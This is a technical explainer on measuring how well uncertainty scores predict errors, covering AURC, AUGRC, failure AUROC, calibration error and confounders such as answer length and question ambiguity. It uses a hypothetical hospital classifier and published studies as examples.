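In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, a study of Android malware detectors, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) keep excess AURC because it emphasizes confident errors. They point out that a confident error stays among the accepted predictions even when the user rejects many others, so an analyst may never check it. AUGRC, which they also considered, ranked the methods much as excess AURC did (rank correlation 0.91). They acknowledge that excess AURC still depends on the error rate, so they report it alongside classification performance.

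In one of their results, a detector called DRMD had the best classification performance, but its most confident 1% of predictions were wrong 13.0% of the time. The typical overall error rate was 8.1%, so a user who accepted only those predictions would have had a higher error rate than one who accepted predictions at random. Among the most confident 10%, the error rate was 5.5%.

The weight AURC gives to confident errors is therefore reasonable for someone who will act only on the most confident predictions, but it makes little sense for the hospital, which wants to refer perhaps a fifth of its photographs. AURC counts the risk at 1% coverage, where the hospital will never operate, as much as the risk at 80%.

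### Mislabelled cases among the confident failures

Some confident failures may come from problems in the data rather than mistakes by the classifier. Traub and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 images behind the most confident failures of both the DeepGamblers and the dropout scores. The images they show were either highly ambiguous or mislabeled. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", a classifier that confidently answers "cat" is correct, but its answer is counted as a confident failure.

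They show only a few images and don't count how many confident failures have this cause, so the share could be quite different on other data sets. But wrong labels are a particular problem among confident predictions, because so few of those are real errors. Suppose the doctors at the hospital recorded the wrong diagnosis for 1% of the photographs, at random. A group of 100 photographs that the classifier labelled perfectly would then have about one apparent failure, as many as the least uncertain group has. The most uncertain group has 30 failures, so one wrong label there would hardly matter.

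AURC magnifies the problem. Among 1,000 photographs, a failure on the most confident one adds about 0.0075 to the AURC, nearly a fifth of the current classifier's total, while a failure in the middle of the list adds about 0.0007. For AUGRC, the most confident failure counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. Before comparing classifiers by AURC, the hospital should have a doctor re-examine the most confident failures without seeing the recorded label or the prediction. It should do this for both classifiers so that neither benefits from extra corrections.

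### Estimating AURC from a limited test set

The weight on confident errors also makes AURC harder to estimate. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that AURC is an error rate in which each case has a weight of

−ln(1 − G),

where G is the share of all cases with the same or lower confidence. The weights average one. A case in the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of 0.69, and a case at the boundary of the most confident 1% has a weight of 4.6. Towards the very top, the weight grows without limit.

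These weights describe the whole population of cases, which the tester never sees. In a test set of n cases, the usual calculation of AURC gives the case in position r, counting from the least confident, a weight of

1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − r + 1).

When 1,000 photographs are ranked by confidence, the middle one has a weight of 0.69 and the most confident has a weight of 7.5. Zhou and colleagues' error formula gives standard deviations of about 0.03 and 1.3, respectively, for these weights around their population values, so the estimate is least certain where a failure counts most.

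The usual AURC estimate is generally biased, but Zhou and colleagues prove that it approaches the population value as the test set grows. Their bound on the estimate's error shrinks as √(ln(n)/n), so increasing the test set from 1,000 to 10,000 cases reduces the bound by a factor of about 2.7. The sampling error of an ordinary error rate would shrink by a factor of 3.2. They checked the estimate on images and product reviews by dividing the test data into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and comparing each batch's AURC with that of the full test set. The estimate's error fell steadily as the batches got larger, while the error of a simpler approximation called SELE sometimes grew.

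The hospital's group table isn't detailed enough to give the exact AURC. The current classifier has one failure among its 100 least uncertain photographs. The AURC is about 0.043 if the misclassified photograph is the most confident in that group, and about 0.038 if it is the least confident. The failure AUROC differs by only 0.001 between these two positions. AURC should therefore be calculated from the individual scores, with failures spread evenly over tied cases, as Herzog and colleagues do.

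To judge whether two classifiers differ by more than chance, the hospital can bootstrap the difference in their scores on the measure, calculating both scores on the same resampled photographs each time. This usually gives a narrower interval than resampling separately for each classifier, because a draw with many difficult photographs affects both. The interval for AURC will still be unreliable if there are only a few confident failures.

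### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the user will do with the ranking:

| Decision | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Reviewers can check a fixed number of cases | Number of failures among the most uncertain cases they can check, and number left over |
| The error rate among unreviewed cases must stay below a limit | Highest coverage at which the selective risk is safely below the limit |
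| Choosing among scores for the same predictions, with the amount of review undecided | Failure AUROC |
| Choosing among complete systems, with the amount of review undecided | AUGRC, with accuracy next to it |
| Users will act only on the most confident predictions | Selective risk at low coverage, or AURC if someone has checked the labels |

When two scores rank the same predictions, accuracy is the same for both, so the score with the higher failure AUROC always has the lower (better) AUGRC. The choice between these measures matters only if the predictions differ. If the user knows roughly how many predictions can be reviewed, Traub and colleagues suggest averaging the generalized risk over only the relevant range of coverage. For a hospital that can review up to a fifth of its photographs, that range is 80% to 100%.

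The malware study shows how much the choice can matter. For analysts who can review 400 apps a month, DRMD was the best of the 16 options that Herzog and colleagues tested, because the 400 apps it was most uncertain about accounted for 30.6% of its errors. Reviewing 400 apps at random would have caught about 11.7%. But DRMD had a worse excess AURC than eight of the others, and its most confident predictions were unusually unreliable.

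The measure also has to count the errors the user cares about. Herzog and colleagues tested two confidence scores on the same predictions from a detector called HCC. The softmax probability had the better excess AURC, and its 400 most uncertain apps contained 27.4% of the errors, compared with 17.2% for a score based on similar training examples. But after rejecting uncertain apps, the detector's F1 score was only 25.8% with the softmax probability and 43.2% with the other score. F1 combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct, and it gives no credit for correctly passing harmless apps. Rejecting many borderline but correct malware alarms can therefore lower F1 even when it removes more errors overall. (The two scores also rejected different numbers of apps, so the comparison isn't entirely about ranking.)

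No single number shows where in the ranking the failures are. Suppose the hospital tries another uncertainty score on the current classifier's predictions, and the failures per group are now 8, 5, 5, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 60. The accuracy, failure AUROC, AUGRC and trend test result are exactly the same as before. But a doctor who can recheck only 100 photographs would now find 60 errors instead of 30. Someone choosing by AURC would still prefer the old score, because AURC is now 0.057 instead of 0.039. It is higher because the least uncertain group has 8 errors instead of 1.

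A plot of the groups shows both the advantage and the problem. The hospital could use the new score to choose photographs for review, but it shouldn't assume the least uncertain ones are safe. It should also look at those 8 photographs, since they might be mislabeled or share a feature the classifier handles badly.

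## Running the check when predictions are numbers

Suppose the hospital also has a network that estimates the thickness of the retina from a photograph, in micrometres (µm). Hardly any estimate matches the measured thickness exactly, so the tester can't count wrong predictions without first deciding how large an error matters. But many such networks also predict a standard deviation, σ, for each estimate, so the tester can check whether the errors are as large as predicted. If σ is 10 µm and the errors follow a normal distribution, about 68% of such estimates should fall within 10 µm of the truth and about 95% within 20 µm.

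### Comparing predicted and observed error sizes

The tester sorts the photographs by σ, divides the list into groups of equal size, and calculates two numbers for each group. The first is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. For errors of 2, −4, 4 and −8 µm, the squares average 25, so the RMSE is 5 µm. The second is the root mean variance (RMV), which is the square root of the average σ².

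The RMV is the right number to compare with the RMSE, not the average σ. If half the predictions in a group have a σ of 5 and half have a σ of 15, and every σ is correct, the RMSE will be about 11.2. The RMV is also about 11.2, but the average σ is 10.

Here are invented results for 300 photographs in three groups of 100:

| Group | RMV (predicted error size) | RMSE (observed error size) | Gap as a share of the RMV |
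|---|---|---|---|
| 1, least uncertain | 5 µm | 10 µm | 100% |
| 2 | 10 µm | 13 µm | 30% |
| 3, most uncertain | 20 µm | 16 µm | 20% |

The RMSE rises from group to group, so σ is useful for ranking the errors. It is poorly calibrated, though, because the errors are twice as large as predicted in the first group and smaller than predicted in the last. With 100 normally distributed errors in a group, the 95% margin of error on the RMSE is about 14%, so these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

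Over all 300 photographs, the RMV and the RMSE are both 13.2 µm, so a tester who compared only these two numbers would find nothing wrong. Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues found the same cancellation in real models (*Uncertain of uncertainties?*, 2023). They tested nine random forests (ensembles of decision trees) that predict how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water. In seven of them, low uncertainties were too low and high ones too high, yet an overall measure of miscalibration was close to zero.

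Rasmussen and colleagues plot each group's RMSE against its RMV and fit a straight line, which should have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The hospital's three groups give a slope of 0.39 and an intercept of 8.5 µm. The hospital can also use the line to correct each σ by replacing it with 0.39σ + 8.5. This changes 5, 10 and 20 µm to about 10.4, 12.4 and 16.2 µm, close to the observed errors, and keeps the cases in the same order. As with the lookup table, the hospital should check the line on separate photographs.

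Some models' uncertainty estimates need little correction. In *Uncertainty-aware machine learning to predict non-cancer human toxicity*, the RMSE of successive groups of chemicals followed each group's average predicted uncertainty.

### Expected normalized calibration error

The expected normalized calibration error, or ENCE, averages the last column of the table over the N groups:

ENCE = (1/N) Σ |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

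For the hospital, this is (1.00 + 0.30 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.50, or 50%. The measure penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, because a group can contribute at most 1 when its σ is too high, but there is no upper limit when its σ is too low.

Published ENCE values may not be comparable, because some researchers use a different formula. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati, 2026) compares the mean variance with the mean squared error, without taking square roots. With that formula, the hospital's ENCE would be 135%.

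ENCE also depends on the number of groups. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, shows that for perfectly calibrated predictions it grows with the square root of that number. More groups means fewer cases in each, so each RMSE strays further from its expected value, and taking absolute differences prevents these deviations from cancelling. For M cases with normal errors, the average ENCE of a perfect σ is about

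√(N / (πM)).

With 1,000 cases, the formula gives 5.6% for 10 groups and 11.3% for 40. In Pernot's simulated example, 5,000 cases in 36 groups gave about 5%. The formula is only a guide, because the size of the effect also depends on how the errors and uncertainties are distributed.

Pernot corrects for this by calculating ENCE for several numbers of groups, plotting it against √N, and extending a fitted straight line back to √N = 0. If the predictions are well calibrated, the line should meet the vertical axis near zero. For the 13,885 molecular energies from the earlier discussion of ties, the line gives 4.5% at 16 groups and 1.9% at the axis. Grouping therefore caused most of the apparent miscalibration at 16 groups, but the remaining 1.9% was significantly above zero.

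Choosing which points to fit takes some judgement. Pernot left out the smallest numbers of groups, where a few very large errors distorted the result, and for one set of materials data this left only six points. The number of groups matters less for a badly calibrated model, because ENCE hardly changes as long as that number is small. Pernot still advises comparing two models only when the grouping is identical.

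A low ENCE, like a low ECE, doesn't show that the uncertainty is informative. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (Dai, Adhikari and Wen, 2024) describes the coefficient of variation as a safeguard. This is the standard deviation of the σ values divided by their mean, so it is zero if σ never changes. A high value doesn't prove that the uncertainty is informative either, since random σ values can also vary widely.

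### Keeping an error rate

The tester can keep using error rates by setting a tolerance. For example, if a thickness error of more than 20 µm would change a doctor's decision, any error above 20 µm counts as a failure. The intervals, trend test and failure AUROC from the earlier sections then apply unchanged.

The choice of tolerance strongly affects the result. If the errors in the three groups are normally distributed with the RMSEs in the table, the expected failure rates are:

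| Tolerance | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 µm | 62% | 70% | 75% |
| 20 µm | 5% | 12% | 21% |
| 40 µm | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

With a tolerance of 5 µm the groups look similar, and with 40 µm only one or two of the 300 photographs would count as failures. The tolerance, like any failure rule, should therefore be fixed in advance, based on the decision that depends on the estimate.

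An error rate also leaves out most of the information about how large the errors are. Errors of 21 and 200 µm count the same, and so do errors of 0 and 19 µm. This can help when a few measurements are faulty. A single error of 200 µm in the first group would raise its RMSE from 10 to about 22 µm but add only one failure.

The tolerance must be the same for every case. If the tester instead counts errors larger than 2σ, a perfect σ gives a failure rate of about 5% in every group, so the plot is flat, just as it would be for a worthless score. Counting errors beyond a multiple of σ tests calibration. The results usually appear as coverage, which here means the share of true values that fall inside the predicted interval, not the share of cases kept.

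### Why a perfect uncertainty estimate gives a modest rank correlation

Many studies skip the groups and report Spearman's rank correlation between σ and the absolute error. The tester ranks the n cases once by σ and once by absolute error, and takes the difference d between each case's two ranks. If there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, but even a perfect σ would not usually bring it close to 1. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes 1 as perfect agreement and higher values as better, which is correct as a description of the formula.

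This is because σ describes a whole distribution of possible errors, and each case supplies only one error from it. When σ is 20 µm, one estimate in five still lands within 5 µm of the truth by luck. For two cases with normal errors, the probability that the one with the higher σ has the larger error is (2/π) arctan(r), where r is the ratio of the two σ values:

| Ratio of the two σ values | Probability that the higher σ has the larger error |
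|---|---|
| 1.1 | 53% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 10 | 94% |

So even when one σ is correctly twice the other, the errors come out in the opposite order 30% of the time.

Rasmussen and colleagues simulated this by drawing errors from normal distributions with known standard deviations (σ), so no estimate of σ could have been better than the values they used. The rank correlation was 0.55 when σ was spread evenly over a wide range. It fell to 0.31 when they kept only σ values between 0.5 and 1.5, which they consider a more realistic spread for chemical data.

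Averaging 100 errors for each σ raised the correlation to 0.99, because the random variation in individual errors averaged out. Grouping has the same effect, so a correlation between group averages can be close to 1 even when σ is a poor predictor of the error in any one case. It therefore isn't comparable with a correlation calculated from individual cases.

Error can differ usefully between uncertainty groups even when the correlation is modest. For the random forest trained on the most molecules, the rank correlation was only 0.14, yet the RMSE was nearly twice as high in the most uncertain group as in the least uncertain one.

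### How the test set changes the correlation

The ceiling varies between studies because it depends on how much the true σ varies among the test cases. Rasmussen and colleagues showed this with a toy model that had learned the curve y = x³ from noisy examples with x between −4 and 4. The model's rank correlation was 0.05 on 1,000 test cases from the same range and 0.65 on 1,000 cases with x between −6 and 6.

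A third of the cases in the wider test set lay outside the training range, where both the errors and the predicted uncertainties were much larger. The correlation of 0.65 therefore shows mainly that the model's uncertainty distinguished unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Among familiar inputs, the uncertainty was almost useless for predicting errors. The correlation of 0.05 there could easily be chance, because with 1,000 cases an unrelated score would produce a correlation beyond ±0.06 about 5% of the time.

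To judge a correlation, Rasmussen and colleagues calculate what it would be if the model's σ values were correct. They replace each real error with a random draw from a normal distribution with the predicted σ, calculate the rank correlation, and repeat this about 1,000 times. For the toy model, the average simulated correlation was 0.27 on the narrow test set and 0.65 on the wide one. The model's actual correlation was well below that average on the narrow set, where the inputs were familiar, and matched it on the wide set.

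This reference tests whether the σ values are consistent with the errors, not whether they are useful. In another experiment, Rasmussen and colleagues predicted the energy needed to remove an electron from metal compounds. One network's uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.41, well below its reference of 0.56. Another network, about equally accurate, had a correlation of only 0.22, but this was close to its reference of 0.27. A chemist who wants to recheck the least reliable predictions would probably prefer the first network. That network missed its reference because its highest uncertainties were much too large, which hardly matters for choosing what to recheck. A nearly constant σ would have a reference near zero, which it could match without helping the chemist find the larger errors.

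A similar problem affects curves that show how the average error falls as the user removes the most uncertain cases. Researchers often compare these curves with an "oracle" that removes the cases with the largest errors first, but no uncertainty estimate can predict which errors will be large by chance. Rasmussen and colleagues note that Pernot has proposed replacing the oracle with errors simulated from σ here too.

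Tolloso and colleagues used the oracle comparison for ensembles that predict molecular energies. When they moved from familiar arrangements of atoms to higher-energy ones, the ranking improved, but ENCE (by their formula) became about four times as high with one training method and seven times as high with another. They explain that the errors at high energies were larger and easier to rank, so the improved ranking doesn't mean that the uncertainty estimates became better. The networks also underestimated the size of those errors more severely.

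### Good order with a bad scale, and the reverse

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* tested dropout on networks that replace engineering simulations. Dropout's uncertainty ranked errors usefully but needed recalibration. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error across points on the same car body averaged 0.561 over 100 cars. The root mean square of the errors, each divided by its σ, was 4.27 when it should have been 1. Errors were therefore typically about four times as large as predicted, and intervals meant to contain 95% of the true values contained only 51%.

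For each of the four predicted quantities, the researchers then multiplied σ by a constant between 3.6 and 5.0 that they had fitted on 100 other cars. This brought the standardized error to 1.00 and the coverage to 94.8%. The ranking within each quantity stayed the same.

Ranking points within a case is also different from ranking whole cases. The same study tested networks on seven simulated car crashes not used in training. In two of the crashes, the dropout network's errors were 1.77 times as large as in the other five, but its uncertainty was slightly lower. With another method, the errors were 3.54 times as large and the uncertainty was about the same. Seven crashes are too few for a general conclusion, but neither network's uncertainty would have helped an engineer choose which of them to simulate in full. The tester should therefore sort the items the user will choose between, whether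 those are points on a car or whole crashes.

A study of Parkinson's disease had the opposite result: the uncertainties had a reasonable scale after correction but barely ranked the errors. In *Uncertainty-aware personalized estimation of Parkinson’s disease severity from longitudinal speech*, Shahriar (2026) trained a network to estimate the severity of a patient's movement symptoms from voice recordings. On ten held-out patients, the average absolute error was 0.56 points on the clinical scale. The raw uncertainties were far too small, so Shahriar multiplied them by 6.21. Intervals of ±1σ then contained 62% of the true scores and ±2σ contained 88%, fairly close to the 68% and 95% expected for normally distributed errors.

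But the correlation between uncertainty and error was −0.01. As the simulations show, a low correlation can be due to luck in individual errors, so comparing groups is a useful second check. Shahriar divided the predictions into low, medium and high uncertainty and found similar median errors in all three. The errors in the high group were somewhat more spread out, which a median can miss. Comparing the groups' RMSEs would be a better test of whether large errors were more common there. Shahriar concludes that the uncertainties describe the overall variability of the predictions but are not validated as a guide to how reliable any individual prediction is. A doctor could use them to judge roughly how far off the network's estimates tend to be, but not to decide which patients to examine again.

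## Ruling out other explanations for the pattern

An error rate that rises with uncertainty shows that the two are correlated in the test set, but it doesn't show why. Suppose 500 of the hospital's 1,000 photographs are blurred because the patients have cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Suppose also that the classifier mislabels 30% of the blurred photographs and 2% of the clear ones, and that every blurred photograph has a higher uncertainty score than every clear one. Within each type, the score is unrelated to whether the classifier's label is wrong.

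The classifier makes 160 errors, about 2 in each of the five least uncertain groups and 30 in each of the others. The failure AUROC is 0.76, the same as for the hospital's current classifier in the earlier example. But the score only separates blurred photographs from the rest, which anyone could do by eye.

The AUROC doesn't show this because it compares every failure with every correct prediction, regardless of photograph type. In 57% of the pairs, one photograph is blurred and the other is clear, and the failure has the higher score in 95% of those. In the remaining pairs, both photographs are of the same type, and the score does no better than chance.

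In this example, the jump in error rate from 2% to 30% suggests that there are two types of photograph. In real data, the uncertainty scores of different types usually overlap, which makes the types harder to spot. If the share of blurred photographs rose steadily from 5% in the first group to 95% in the last, the error rate would rise smoothly from about 3% to 29%.

### Splitting by type

The tester can expose the problem by sorting and grouping each type of photograph separately. The error rate is then about 2% in every group of clear photographs and 30% in every group of blurred ones, and the failure AUROC is about 0.5 for each type.

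Each type of photograph has fewer failures than the whole test set, so chance affects its AUROC more. With 10 failures among the clear photographs, an uncertainty score unrelated to failure would have an AUROC between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of test sets. With 150 failures among the blurred photographs, the range is 0.44 to 0.56. The tester can combine the two types by comparing each failure only with successes of the same type, which gives a single AUROC with a margin of error of about 0.05.

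Another option is to shuffle the scores within each type a few thousand times and recalculate the ordinary AUROC each time. Shuffling preserves the differences in scores between types but removes any relationship between scores and errors within a type. In the example, the shuffled scores would usually give an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.78, so the observed 0.76 is no evidence that the score predicts errors within a type.

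Both methods depend on correct type labels. Suppose the hospital's records are wrong about cataracts for 10% of each type. Then 50 of the photographs recorded as clear are really blurred, and these have the high scores and most of the errors. The failure AUROC among the photographs recorded as clear is 0.78, although the score still only separates blurred photographs from clear ones.

### Testing whether the score adds anything

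Splitting becomes impractical when there are several possible explanations. Two types, three ranges of answer length and five classes already make 30 subsets, most with few failures. A regression can handle them together. The tester uses part of the data to fit a model that predicts the probability of failure p from everything except the uncertainty score, and then fits a second model that includes it:

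log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × type + b₂ × length + b₃ × class + c × score

The tester then compares the two models on the rest of the data, using failure AUROC and the Brier score. In the cataract example, a model that uses only the type has an AUROC of 0.76, and adding the uncertainty score doesn't improve it. The uncertainty score's coefficient c would be large in a regression without the type, but near zero once the type was included.

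The formula assumes that the log-odds of an error change linearly with length and score. If they don't, the score may seem to add information only because it makes up for a poorly fitted length effect, so the tester should also try grouping length into ranges or fitting a curve. The formula should use the predicted class, because a user won't know the true class of a new case. Including both classes would identify every error without the score, since an error is a case where the two differ.

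The tester also has to decide which variables to include in the baseline model. A sensible baseline contains what the user could know without the uncertainty score. Blur, for example, is a good reason for a classifier to be uncertain, and if the baseline included everything that makes a photograph difficult, adding even an excellent score would not improve its predictions of error.

### Class mix

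Some classes are harder than others, so a score that varies with the class can seem to predict errors. *Artificial intelligence to detect malignant eyelid tumors from photographic images* (2022) allows a partial test of this explanation. Li, Qiang and colleagues trained a network to tell malignant eyelid tumours from benign ones and grouped the test images by the probability of the predicted class. The network mislabelled 7 of 110 malignant tumours (6.4%) and 80 of 372 benign ones (21.5%).

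When the predicted probability was above 0.9, the error rate was 0% for malignant tumours and about 8% for benign ones. Below 0.7, it was over 20% for each type and over 35% overall. If the probability had only reflected the true class, no group's overall error rate could have exceeded 21.5% except by chance. The probability therefore seems to contain information about errors beyond the tumour's true class.

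When the network called a tumour malignant, it was wrong 44% of the time (80 of 183), compared with 2% when it called a tumour benign. An overall error rate of 35% among low-probability predictions could therefore arise if most of them were "malignant". But that would raise the error rate for benign tumours and lower it for malignant ones, because calling a malignant tumour malignant is correct. Li and colleagues found that both rates rose, which counts against this explanation, although the rate for malignant tumours is based on only seven errors.

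The 0% error rate is also uncertain because the network labelled only 103 malignant tumours correctly. The high-probability group therefore contained at most 103, and the upper 95% limit on its error rate is at least 3%. The overall error rate at high probabilities will also vary between hospitals with the proportion of tumours that are malignant. Even if the rates of 0% and 8% held everywhere, the overall rate would be 4% in a group with equal numbers of malignant and benign tumours, and about 7% in a group where a tenth were malignant.

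### Answer length

With language models, the length of an answer can affect both its uncertainty score and whether it is marked wrong. Long answers tend to have low probabilities, and some automatic measures of correctness also penalize them.

One of these is ROUGE-L, which counts the words that an answer and a reference share in the same order. Its usual form combines the share of the answer's words that match (precision) with the share of the reference's words that match (recall):

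F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" has an F1 score of 1. "The capital of France is Paris" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.29. Several published studies use a threshold of 0.5, which would count this correct answer as a failure.

In an invented example, a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 10 of each are wrong. The error rate is the same for both lengths, so using length as the uncertainty score gives a failure AUROC of 0.5. But if the correctness measure also marks half of the 40 correct long answers as wrong, the AUROC rises to 0.71. If it instead marked 10 correct answers of each length as wrong, the AUROC would stay at 0.5.

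*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves this result in general. Errors in the correctness measure that are independent of the uncertainty score add noise and can pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but they don't systematically favour any score. Errors related to the score distort the ranking of scores, and a larger test set doesn't correct the distortion.

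They also looked for this distortion in practice by testing eight uncertainty scores on four question-answering data sets with four language models, changing only which of seven correctness measures they used. Some measures counted shared words, some compared numerical representations of the texts, and others used a judge model. The choice of measure changed which uncertainty scores ranked best.

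The clearest evidence comes from two deliberately crude scores, the answer's length in tokens and its length in characters. Both were competitive with the real uncertainty scores under the word-based and representation-based measures, but ranked last under judge models.

To find out which measures to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers. Judge models agreed best with the human labels, and their ratings depended least on answer length. One of the best was AlignScore, a language model trained to check whether two texts agree on the facts. Using only ROUGE-L's recall also removes the penalty for long answers, but then a model can be marked correct for listing many guesses if one of them is right.

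A judge model and an uncertainty score can share other biases. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same language model as the judge and as part of the uncertainty score could inflate the result. They also suggest that a judge's ratings and a model's stated confidence might both be affected by writing style. They tested only questions with a single answer.

A tester can easily detect the length problem by including answer length as one of the scores. If length predicts errors nearly as well as the real uncertainty score, people should label a sample of short and long answers. If their labels confirm that long answers are wrong more often, length is a genuine predictor, and the regression can show whether the uncertainty score adds to it.

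### Ambiguous questions

Even a model that knows Pac-Man well can give varied answers to a question like "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The game has 256 levels, but the difficulty stops rising after level 21, and the question doesn't specify which number to give.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) compares error rates at different levels of semantic entropy, separately for clear and ambiguous questions. The error rate rose strongly with uncertainty on clear questions, but was similar at low and high uncertainty on ambiguous ones.

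Ambiguity is very unlikely to have created the overall pattern in AmbigQA, one of the question sets. The model Qwen3-14B answered 55% of the clear questions and 50% of the ambiguous ones correctly, as graded by a judge model. A score that only separated ambiguous questions from clear ones would therefore have had a failure AUROC of about 0.53. Ambiguity mainly weakened a real relationship between uncertainty and errors here, so an overall result can also understate how well a score works on clear questions.

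The rule for what counts as a failure can make error rates differ between types of question. Another question set contains yes/no questions, some with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. Either answer counts as correct when the evidence conflicts, so Qwen3-14B got all of those questions right but only 56% of the others. In that set, the type of question alone helps predict whether an answer counts as a failure.

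Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) used a different rule in *Why Don't You Know?*, counting any answer to an ambiguous question as a failure unless the model asked for clarification. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several valid answers, and one too vague to answer. The generated answers were similar in length for all three types, so length was unlikely to explain the differences.

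Questions with several valid answers and vague questions had opposite effects on uncertainty. Having several valid answers raised uncertainty without making the models wrong. If four answers are equally good, a model that knows them all may give each a probability of only 25%. When a question was vague, the models almost never asked for clarification. They often picked one interpretation and answered consistently, so they were less uncertain than on questions they got wrong because they lacked the knowledge.

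Goloburda and colleagues measured ranking quality with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which compares the gain from rejecting uncertain answers with the gain from a perfect ranking. It is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ranking. Averaged over five models, the PRR of semantic entropy was 0.59 on single-answer questions, 0.43 on questions with several valid answers, and 0.44 on a mixture of single-answer and vague questions. The PRR of stated confidence fell from 0.61 on single-answer questions to 0.26 on questions with several valid answers. All 16 uncertainty scores they tested had a lower PRR in both of the other settings than on single-answer questions.

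#### Why the link can break

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why uncertainty predicts errors better on clear questions. They define a model's epistemic error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution of answers to the model's distribution, which is zero only when the two are identical. If a question has one correct answer, the epistemic error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer.

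High entropy guarantees a minimum epistemic error because it limits the probability of every answer, including the correct one. With two possible answers and an entropy of 0.50 (in natural logarithms), neither can have a probability above about 80%, so the epistemic error is at least 0.22. With low entropy, most of the probability is on one answer. That answer could be wrong, but a model with a low average error can't be confidently wrong often, so low entropy usually means a low epistemic error.

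Neither argument holds when several answers are correct. One of Tomov and colleagues' questions asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, and they estimate that the true distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model with these probabilities has an entropy of 0.63 and no epistemic error. A model that gives Elsa 99% has an entropy of 0.06 but an epistemic error of about 0.89. More generally, they prove that any set of predicted probabilities could match the true distribution exactly or be far from it, so you can't always tell which from a score calculated from those probabilities alone.

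They tested this by checking how often a score correctly ranks two questions by epistemic error, where 0.5 is chance. Across models and scores, the results ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 on the single-answer questions of TriviaQA, but only from 0.49 to 0.65 on a set of questions with several correct answers and from 0.56 to 0.67 on their version of AmbigQA. They estimated the true distributions by counting how often each fact appears in English Wikipedia, which is only a rough substitute.

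These near-chance results concern epistemic error, which can differ greatly from the rate of wrong answers. Both models in the *Frozen* example would always answer correctly, since Elsa and Anna are both princesses. Low uncertainty would rightly suggest that "Elsa" is a safe answer, even though the second model's probabilities are far from the truth. The theorem therefore doesn't show that uncertainty fails to predict wrong answers to ambiguous questions. The two 2026 studies tested this directly and found that the relationship was weaker but still present.

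The kind of ambiguity may also matter. *MAQA* (2024) reports that AUROC fell more on its own multi-answer questions than on ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. It suggests this is because most ambiguous questions still call for a single answer.

#### Using ambiguity labels

If uncertainty means different things for clear and ambiguous questions, accounting for the type of question should improve error prediction. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained one error predictor for each type and combined their outputs according to how likely the question was to be ambiguous. On AmbigQA, this raised the PRR of semantic entropy for Qwen3-14B from 0.42 to 0.51. When the predictors used all six of the study's uncertainty scores, PRR rose only from 0.56 to 0.57. Many of the improvements in the study were significant under a permutation test, which estimates how large a difference chance alone would produce.

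Part of the gain may not come from ambiguity. With the recorded ambiguity labels instead of predicted ones, semantic entropy reached only 0.47. The contrast was greater on TriviaQA, where a score based on repeated prompting had a PRR of 0.20 alone, 0.20 with the recorded labels and 0.57 with the predicted ones. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that the predicted labels help more because a probability of ambiguity is more informative than a yes-or-no label. However, their ambiguity classifier also used uncertainty scores and other features of the model's answers, so its output could contain direct information about errors. They also chose their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used to report the results, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

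Predicted ambiguity labels are also often wrong. In *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026), the best method for detecting ambiguity reached an average AUROC of only 0.63 across three benchmarks. As with the cataract records, if questions were split by such unreliable labels, much of the difference between clear and ambiguous questions would remain within each group.

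Nahum and colleagues also warn against measuring a question's ambiguity by how much a model's answers vary across clarified versions of it, since the answers may vary only because the model doesn't know which is right. Adjusting for that measure could remove some of the information about errors that a tester wants from the uncertainty score. They instead count the different interpretations of the question without asking the model to answer it.

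### Groups of people

Splitting the results also matters when the types are groups of people, because rejecting uncertain cases can help one group much more than another. Suppose the hospital's patients belong to two groups, A and B, and it refers the 200 most uncertain photographs to a doctor. The numbers are again invented:

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs before referral | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
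| Errors before referral | 40 (5%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (8%) |
| Photographs referred | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Errors referred | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Errors among the rest | 5 of 630 (0.8%) | 35 of 170 (21%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

With referral, the overall error rate falls from 8% to 5%, but almost all of the benefit goes to group A, and the gap between the groups grows from 15 to about 20 percentage points. The classifier's remaining labels for group B are slightly less reliable than before.

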